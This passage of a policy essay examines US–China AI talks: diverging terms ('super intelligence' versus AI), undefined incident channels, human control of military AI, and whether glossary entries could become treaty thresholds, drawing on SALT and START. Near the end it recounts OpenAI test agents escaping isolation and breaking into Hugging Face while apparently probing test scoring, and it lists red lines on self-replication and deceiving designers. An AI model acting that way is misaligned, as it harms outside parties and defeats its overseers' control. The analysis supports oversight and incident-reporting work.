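| 25 September | White House | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| 26 September | Chinese government | China-US AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
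| 28 September | Chinese foreign ministry | "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" |
| 10 November | Bessent | "a new dialogue with China on SI" |

The White House statement also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" or "SI" as the term for the technologies, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. Beijing's statement used "AI". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's description of the dialogue as being "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". Axios and Reuters reported at the time that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". This was polite but did not commit Beijing to adopting the term, and Chinese officials went on saying "artificial intelligence". Three days later, a headline in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain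 exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) included the phrase "inter-governmental dialogue on AI".

Chinese has a ready equivalent for "superintelligence", 超级智能, so this is not a translation problem. The website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) printed the term in quotation marks in *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), its report on a speech by Bessent. A caption in Abiri (2026), written for the Chinese magazine Caixin, uses the phrase 中美人工智能对话 ("China–US AI dialogue"), in which 人工智能 is the ordinary word for AI.

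Some translators remove the difference between the American and Chinese terms. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent on "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". Sputnik's Chinese service translates this as 人工智能新一轮对话, a new *round* of dialogue on AI. A Chinese reader would not learn from this sentence that Washington was using another term, or that Bessent had called the dialogue new. The translation is the Russian agency's own and has no official standing.

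The Chinese name suggests a broad subject, including current chatbots, deepfakes and the technology's economic benefits. It also links the talks to the Geneva meeting, which Beijing had also called an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. "Superintelligence" is much narrower and usually means a system far more capable than people in almost every field. In that sense, the American name would limit the talks to machines that may not exist yet. Sun and Zhang list "super artificial intelligence" as only one of many subjects for the two governments.

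The Trump administration uses the word in a broad sense. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains SI as what is "commonly known as artificial intelligence". But the same article quotes two people who use the word in the narrow sense: Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans, and a congresswoman who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". A reader who applied the White House's meaning to her words might wrongly think she wants to ban AI in general.

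Having two names does no harm while the governments are only talking, but it would matter if either name went into an agreement that outlasted the current US administration. A later administration could read "superintelligence" in its usual sense and argue that a promise about "SI incidents" did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a power company. An agreed definition, even one as short as "SI means artificial intelligence", would prevent this. The leaders' reported agreement on the word, if Beijing did agree, does not define it.

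### What counts as an incident

In September the two sides also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Chinese wording in Abiri's caption is 人工智能相关事件 ("AI-related incidents"), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the same phrase in English. Neither wording sets a minimum level of harm. In November Bessent said the channel was for "serious" incidents, and InfoCom also reports that the White House meant it to calm serious incidents. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, calls it a channel for 重大突發事件 (sudden major incidents).

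These descriptions would cover different incidents. If a Chinese company's customer-service program leaked a few hundred American addresses, that would be an AI-related incident but hardly a serious one. If someone quietly altered an AI model's training data over two years, the incident might be serious but not sudden. According to InfoCom, the announcement did not specify which incidents justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

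In comments to AFP printed by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident as "a stolen model", "an AI-enabled intrusion" or "a market crash". Each would involve different officials, and a person who could explain an intrusion might know nothing about share prices. The existing glossaries don't settle the question. The ten risk terms that the American team added in 2025 and 2026 include neither "incident" nor "superintelligence".

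### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so there are no official English and Chinese texts of it to compare.

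The closest Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's account, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal for cooperation, whereas Bessent described an agreement already reached, and it is also not limited to military matters.

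| Case | Breach of the 2024 principle? | Breach of Bessent's version? | Contrary to Xi's aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program launches a nuclear missile without a human decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program plans an air campaign and a general approves it | No | No | Probably not |
| A munition chooses between two trucks by itself | No | Yes under "any military decisions", probably not under "major military actions" | Unclear, if an operator can still call it off |
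| A company's AI agent escapes its test environment and nobody can stop it | No | No | Yes |

The third case matters most to armies, and Bessent's sentence can be read in two ways on it. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which supports the narrower reading, under which a commander could order an invasion and leave thousands of individual targets to machines.

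Bessent's verb is also weaker than the one in 2024. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by confirming each target on a list she has no time to check. His version omits the conditions about information, testing and training that the American glossary gives for "meaningful human control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserved certain decisions for people. Bessent's account lists no such decisions.

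Bessent had used different words again in a speech nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". "Human judgment" is close to the Pentagon's established phrase for autonomous weapons, which the American glossary reproduces. Bessent's staff could easily have taken it from the Pentagon or chosen ordinary words, so the resemblance is not evidence that they had read the glossary.

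### The November exchange and the search for a mandate

The White House wanted the next exchange "by" November, according to InfoCom, while Xinhua said it would take place "in" November. Economic officials organised the September discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and National Business Daily (2026), covering the same press conference, adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The commerce ministry could call it a "first dialogue" more than two years after Geneva because it was the first under that mechanism.

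On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the "competent department" (主管部门), according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Her ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva. United Daily News later reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda, the participants and the topics. By 1 December there was no public sign that it had taken place. The two governments could perhaps count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since AI was on its agenda, but that would not explain what the separate meeting was for.

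Nor has either government announced a mandate to define terms. The closest thing to one is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which 中财网's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) reproduces. It suggests that the November talks could begin with two questions:

- what circumstances count as a "major risk" (重大风险)
- which model behaviours amount to "serious loss of control" (严重失控).

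The commentary argues that the two sides cannot coordinate anything further if they define "major risk" differently. It also proposes that they agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one.

The account says it spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations and to core participants in the Track II talks. The Track II participants may well have suggested the questions. CISS and Brookings had discussed classifying AI risks and sorting them into levels in Munich in February 2025, and the commentary calls for the same two steps (分类和分级). But Chinese regulators have long used these two terms together, for example in the Data Security Law of 2021, which sorts data by type and importance. The commentary attributes only a general remark to the negotiating side, that time had been short in September and the two countries planned to advance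 specific issues in November. It does not say that anyone had instructed officials to write definitions.

Abiri, another adviser, thinks the talks should turn instead to what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule could set out required tests without first defining a "major risk", but officials would still have to agree on which systems need them.

### Did the glossaries reach the governments?

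The official wording from these talks that the two governments released or the press quoted neither cites the AI glossaries nor reproduces their definitions. The American statements use "super intelligence", which does not appear in the ten risk entries, and the Chinese statements use "artificial intelligence" without defining it. "Human control" appears in both the glossaries and the statements, but it was common in diplomacy before either team wrote an entry. The negotiators' private papers might show a connection to the glossaries.

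The strongest argument that the unofficial teams influenced the official talks is that they agreed on the principle on nuclear weapons months before the presidents did. But the principle was already American policy by 2022, so the White House did not need the teams to come up with it. The unofficial talks may have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts could accept the principle, or by giving those experts an argument to take home, though neither would have required a glossary.

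Participants generally claim a less direct influence on the talks than supplying text. In Brookings' podcast, Edelman says that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" and rely on outside experts to explore ideas. Governments can then use some of the results or reject them. A definition could plausibly reach a negotiator this way, but Edelman names no term that did.

Sun and Zhang proposed a more formal link between unofficial and official talks in November 2024. The two governments could authorise Track II talks before an official round, so that experts could reach a preliminary consensus or identify where they differed. The governments could then use further unofficial talks to review the results. Such an authorisation would be good evidence that the governments wanted the experts' definitions, but neither has announced one.

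By June 2026 Sun was suggesting that the two countries extend human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. He cautioned that "the definition and scope" would need further discussion, which could begin in Track II. Five months later Bessent announced the extension of human control to military decisions in general, and neither government has published an accompanying definition.

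## Could glossary entries define AI thresholds?

The glossaries help readers understand what a speaker means by a word, but a threshold has to determine whether a state must act now. When that question arises, at least one government may have a reason to answer no.

### What a threshold definition needs

Suppose that the United States and China promise to warn each other when a company loses control of an AI system. One day, officials in one capital will have to decide whether that has happened, and officials in the other will judge whether they decided honestly. The definition they use should meet five tests:

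- the rival can observe whether someone has crossed the threshold
- officials can apply it before the harm occurs
- it has the same meaning in both languages
- it still sorts cases sensibly after the technology changes
- someone who can commit the state has endorsed it.

It is hard to define a threshold that other states can observe and that also gives early warning. Anyone can see from abroad that an attack has blacked out a city, but by then the harm has happened. A model's ability to plan such an attack exists earlier, but perhaps only its developer's staff know about it.

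How strict the tests must be also depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it only obliges a state to report its own accident, the rival doesn't need to be able to observe the accident. If the threshold limits what a state may build, or crossing it gives the rival an excuse for sabotage, both sides need to be able to check whether it has been crossed.

### "Heavy" missiles, 1972 to 1991

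In the *SALT I Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted this rule because a larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads, which would threaten American missiles in their silos. But the agreement does not specify how large a missile must be to count as heavy.

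On the day of signature, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that a promise not to "significantly" enlarge the silos meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding, so both sides shared the figure. The same day, the Americans expressed regret that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. They announced that they would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, but the Soviet side never accepted this definition.

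The dispute came within three years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical account by a conservative think tank, the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, with about 100. The United States had given notice that it would count anything above 70 cubic metres as heavy. The SS-19 was heavy by that standard, which only the United States had adopted. The Carter administration concluded that the missile's size was "not a violation".

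Even the agreed figure for silos was unclear, because the negotiators had not specified which dimension it applied to. Making a cylindrical silo 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 15 percent. Making it 15 percent wider increases the volume by about 32 percent, and doing both increases it by about 52 percent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the limit allowed the full increase in only one dimension, or some combination of the two. The published sentence refers only to "dimensions". To set a threshold, the parties therefore need to agree on what to measure as well as on a number.

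In November 1975, an American paper accompanying the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed the definition among the unresolved issues. In the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), the definition switched from volume to weight. A heavy ICBM was one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signature. Throw-weight is the weight of the reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys or similar aids. The two governments then named the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM.

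Washington thus got a clear line, and Moscow kept the missile that had caused the dispute. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the line survived in the 1991 START treaty. The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a heavy ICBM as one of a type with a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. The SS-19 weighed about 105,600 kilograms and had a throw-weight of 4,350, so it still narrowly counted as light. After 19 years, the two sides had a definition they could apply to a new missile without arguing about what "significantly" meant.

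The START I definition meets all five tests reasonably well. Launch weight means the greatest weight that a missile of that type has demonstrated in flight tests, which the other side could monitor. The definition applies to a missile before anyone fires it in war, and it is the same in English and Russian. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, but the United States and the four successor states that took over the Soviet obligations all ratified it. The definition handles technical change least well, since a lighter missile with more accurate warheads could be as dangerous as an old heavy one.

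The two countries also had a joint body for discussing unclear cases, the Standing Consultative Commission. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), American officials say it met in private to discuss possible breaches and "situations which may be considered ambiguous". One case concerned the phrase "current test range" in the treaty on missile defences. The Americans had listed the ranges in 1972 and left out Kamchatka, and the Soviet side had neither confirmed nor denied the list. When a new radar appeared on Kamchatka in 1975, it was unclear whether it was permitted equipment at an existing range or an unauthorised new range. The Soviet side replied that the range had existed in 1972, and both governments then agreed that the Soviet Union had exactly two such ranges.

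Another case ended without agreement on the disputed term. The Soviet side complained that American shelters over missile silos were "deliberate concealment", which the agreement prohibited. The Americans answered that the shelters only kept out the weather. They reduced the shelters by almost half, and stopped using them in 1979 when the complaints continued. Nobody could prove what the shelters were for, so the commission was more useful than a longer definition would have been.

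### Two glossary entries as thresholds

The American entry for "catastrophic risk" gives figures for the size of a disaster but no probability, so it would not work as an AI threshold on its own. An AI model that might help to cause such a disaster once in a million years carries a risk, as does one that would probably cause it next month. Two governments could therefore accept the entry and still disagree about every system they looked at. They could count the victims after a disaster, but by then it would be too late for the threshold to prevent it.

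The figures are also far higher than those that legislators have chosen. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An accident with 10,000 deaths would qualify under the California law but fall far short of the glossary's figure of a fifth of the American population.

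The entries for "loss of control" do better on timing, since people can lose control of a system before it hurts anyone. They are also general enough to still apply if the technology changes. But a foreign government can rarely see whether engineers in a laboratory are able to stop a model. Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese text, notes in the overview published by Tsinghua CISS that loss of control typically shows up as abnormal operation or behaviour. Outsiders could look for those signs, but a system could behave normally for months while nobody had a working way to stop it.

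The entries fail the language test because the American and Chinese teams set different conditions. They also don't divide loss of control into grades. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing definitions vary too much in scope and timeline to be of practical use. It proposes three grades, "Deviation", "Bounded" and "Strict" loss of control, based on how severe the loss is and how long it lasts. Governments could attach a different duty to each grade, for instance a routine report for the mildest and an immediate call between leaders for the worst. They would still have to agree on the boundaries between grades.

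The Brookings Institution calls its glossary a "living document" and expects the definitions to need further work as technology and doctrine change. That is sensible for a reference work, but the parties to an agreement would need a joint procedure for changes, because neither could accept a trigger that the other's experts were free to rewrite.

### Computing power and red lines

Lawmakers have mostly based AI thresholds on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning.

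An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, carries out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A developer would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach the Californian figure. A rival could probably find a data centre of that size from its power supply and cooling equipment, but it could not tell from a satellite photograph whether the chips had been training one large model, ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions.

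The European rule resembles a definition in START I. The treaty counts a bomber as heavy if it can fly more than 8,000 kilometres, but an observer cannot easily see an aircraft's range. The treaty therefore also presumes that an undeclared type of aircraft is heavy if its surface area, seen from above, is more than 310 square metres, unless its owner can satisfy the other side that it is not. In both cases, the drafters used something measurable as a proxy for what worried them and put the burden of proof on the owner. This approach is probably the most useful idea in the treaty for anyone drafting an AI threshold.

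But training compute is a less steady guide to what a model can do than a bomber's size is to its range. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual estimate, which is below the European figure, yet it competed with the leading American models of the time. Developers can also improve a model by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, which does not count as training. Governments would have to revise a compute threshold every few years, reopening the argument each time.

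These figures aren't binding between the United States and China either. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Chinese framework from which Li took much of his material grades systems by other criteria, which Sheehan and Singer list as a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

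A second approach is to list forbidden abilities and behaviour. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, produced five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024 and published them in English and Chinese. They cover AI systems that

- copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance
- unduly increase their own power
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction
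- carry out serious cyberattacks on their own
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of the above.

The scientists avoided the problem of parallel definitions by agreeing on one text, but words such as "unduly" and "serious" are as vague in Chinese as in English. A system crosses some of the lines as soon as it is *able* to do something, but it crosses the line on power only when it acts. Lines based on ability give earlier warning, but somebody has to test the system and publish an honest result.

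In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had copied themselves in tests, and that this crossed the red line on replication. A sceptic could reply that the researchers had given the models the task, which looks a lot like human approval. No government treated the result as a trigger for action, and without a body to rule on such claims, an announced red line is easy to ignore.

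Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed risk management framework in July 2025. It combines red lines, for risks that nobody should accept, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. Under it, a developer tests a model for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and considers where people will use it and who might misuse it. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend looking at a system's deployment, tools and permissions because people can act on those today. Of these candidates, yellow lines best address the problem of timing, but a rival would still depend on the developer to run the tests and disclose the results.

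The riskiest candidate is "destabilizing AI projects", a phrase from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that states will deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The phrase is a vague threshold for attacks that might start a war. Ding and Jiang, who count arms races as a threat to strategic stability, might call a large new data centre destabilising years before it met the American glossary's definition.

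| Candidate | Can the rival observe it? | Does it apply before the harm? | Same meaning in both languages? | Does it survive technical change? | Can its authors commit both states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ICBM in START I, for comparison | Yes, through flight tests and inspections | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk (US entry) | The disaster, but not the risk | Only with an agreed probability | The figures translate well, but there is no joint text | Yes | No |
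| Loss of control (both entries) | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Partly, from chips and power use | Yes | Yes | No | No, only domestic laws |
| Red lines of the International Dialogues | Some behaviour, but few abilities | Mostly | Broadly, with vague words in both | Mostly | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI thresholds | Only if developers share test results | Yes, through the yellow lines | Probably | If the authors update the tests | No |
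| "Destabilizing AI projects" | Partly, through spying | Yes | No | Yes, because it is so vague | No |

No candidate for an AI threshold meets all five tests. Compute does best on the language test, and the glossary entries do best on durability. This suggests that a workable threshold would combine a presumption based on a measurable quantity, such as compute, with a description of what the parties fear.

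### Loss of control and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill in cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

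This was a loss of control under the Chinese entry. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack targets inside the test, so an attack on a real company was outside the "human-intended objectives". The entry's other condition was also met, because OpenAI's staff can hardly have exercised effective oversight of an attack they did not know about. This holds even if one objects that the first condition requires a system that *cannot* work as intended, and that a single failure does not prove this.

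Whether the incident counts as a loss of control under the American entry depends on the word "unable". OpenAI could presumably have stopped the test if someone had noticed what was happening. On a strict reading, its staff failed to oversee the agents but were not *unable* to, so there was no loss of control. On a looser reading, people who don't know what a system is doing are unable to oversee it, so control was lost until OpenAI found out. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting the incident could reasonably argue for the strict reading.

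Neither entry specifies which humans have to be in control. Hugging Face's staff could not direct the agents at any point, nor could anyone in Beijing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* deals with this by treating control as relative to a specific person or group and to a specific level. OpenAI lost control of some agents for some days, but humanity as a whole kept control of its affairs. A treaty drafter would have to specify that the control that counts is the developer's, or that of whoever was operating the system.

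Suppose that "loss of control" had triggered a duty to notify the other government. Washington would have had to inform Beijing under the Chinese definition, but could have argued under the American one that no duty arose. The deadline would be a problem under both. If notification had been due within 48 hours of the loss of control, the United States would have been in breach before anyone at OpenAI knew what had happened. The period would have to begin when the developer discovers the problem, and the developer would need a separate duty to look for problems.

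The positions could easily be reversed if a Chinese company had a similar accident. Beijing might then regret the breadth of the Chinese entry, which could also oblige it to report many minor failures. A government that has to apply a definition to its own companies will probably want a narrower one than its scholars wrote. American lawmakers have already taken a narrower approach in SB 53, which lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in would not qualify under that heading unless somebody was hurt.

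A broad definition is tolerable when meeting it only leads to a telephone call, but the consequences would be worse if it gave a rival permission to act. A government that wanted to sabotage an American data centre could have pointed to the Chinese definition and claimed that OpenAI had lost control. The attack would have prevented little, because OpenAI had already moved to contain the agents by the time the facts were public.

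Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. This suggests that drafters could improve the threshold by defining it as an event outsiders can detect, such as an AI system entering a computer network without the network owner's permission. Victims in either country could report such an event, and nobody would have to decide whether anyone was "unable" to oversee the system. This definition would miss a system that nobody could stop but that had not yet left the laboratory, so the parties would need another rule for that case.

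### The case for starting from glossaries

The best reason to start from the glossaries is that they already show where a draft would go wrong. The Chinese team's entry for "loss of control" includes systems that miss their objectives, and the American team's does not. A negotiator can settle this in an afternoon by asking whether such failures should count. In 1972, the Americans knew they had no common definition of "heavy" but signed anyway, and they spent years dealing with the result.

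Treaties also need a simpler kind of glossary, one that matches each side's names for the same thing. In SALT II, the two governments recorded that the Soviet RS-18 was the missile Americans called the SS-19, and that the Tupolev-95 was the bomber they called the Bear. Without these pairs, the two sides could have signed a limit on a weapon they knew by different names. American and Chinese officials now have two names for their AI dialogue, so a list of equivalents would be a reasonable first step.

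Definitions can last much longer than the agreements they were written for. The term "self-contained dispensing mechanism", which the five nuclear-weapon states took from New START for their glossary, already appears in SALT II. But that wording went from treaties into a glossary, and the nuclear and cyber glossaries offer no clear case of a definition going from an experts' glossary into a binding agreement. The proposal to build AI thresholds from glossary entries is therefore plausible but untested.

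### Objections

Dong (2025), who worked on the Chinese AI glossary, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that states now compete over how to define AI risk. When Americans emphasise existential risk from "frontier models", they make Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can use their experience of regulation. China presents AI safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise choose the safety benchmarks that suit them. On this view, a government gains an advantage when its definition is accepted, so its rival has good reason to refuse it, and definitions will not settle much.

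Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose dangers are "stark" and "objective". The dispute over the SS-19 weakens this contrast. Anyone can weigh a missile in principle, but the two sides still disagreed about what counted as a heavy one, because Moscow was developing the larger SS-19. They settled the dispute by setting the limit just above that missile. Countries would probably have to do something similar for AI, and set any limit above the best systems that each already had. This would disappoint people who think existing systems are too dangerous, but it would still restrain the next ones.

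Dong considers a single framework for AI risk neither achievable nor necessary. She wants states to manage their different perceptions instead, while keeping practical safeguards and emergency plans. A narrow threshold is compatible with this approach, because two governments can disagree about whether unemployment or superintelligence is the greater danger and still agree that a break-in by an AI agent calls for a warning.

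A different objection is that arms control is the wrong model. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su and Jia (2025), both of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that AI spreads more like solar power than like nuclear technology. Nuclear research came out of a few secret laboratories, while much of AI depends on open collaboration. Nuclear regulators know what the dangers are, even if they may not know where to find them, but nobody can say in advance what all the dangers of AI will be, a condition Su and Jia call 共同无知 ("common ignorance"). They also warn that the comparison with the Cold War leaves out everyone except the two great powers.

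Their argument is strongest against fixed lists of dangers. If regulators cannot foresee a risk, they cannot write a threshold for it, and a glossary of today's risks may distract them from tomorrow's. A standing commission would help, since its members could discuss a new kind of incident without first amending an agreement. The point about other countries is harder to answer. In 1972, two governments owned all the missiles the agreement covered, whereas private companies build most advanced AI systems. Once a developer has published a model, people in any country can run it. A threshold agreed by Washington and Beijing would at best cover what happens under their own jurisdiction.

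But AI rules can borrow a drafting method from arms control without copying its inspectors or its secrecy. Su and Jia mainly object to strict central control of the technology, which they fear would hold back innovation and widen the gap between countries. A duty to report break-ins would not do either. They also suggest that regulators focus on the components through which AI spreads rather than its final form, since its uses are too varied to list. Chips would be an obvious candidate, which would make their approach closer to a compute threshold than to either glossary entry.

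The simplest objection is that the authors have no mandate, so even a good definition from a professor commits nobody. Official authorship is not enough either, since governments wrote the P5 glossary and then disclaimed any legal or political commitment. Only a decision by the two governments, not better wording, can answer this objection.

China might make such a decision more easily than the glossary's status suggests. Experts wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, Li's main Chinese source, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the second version came out, its publishers were already looking for organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. So Beijing could adopt a definition of loss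 of control for its own companies before any talks with Washington produced one, and its negotiators would then find it harder to accept a different one.

The two governments could agree on a definition with very little formality. Semenov needed only one sentence to turn Smith's 10–15 percent figure into a common understanding. At the next round of talks, an American official could read out a definition of a reportable AI incident, and a Chinese official could reply that it corresponds to China's understanding. The hard part is getting both governments to authorise these statements.
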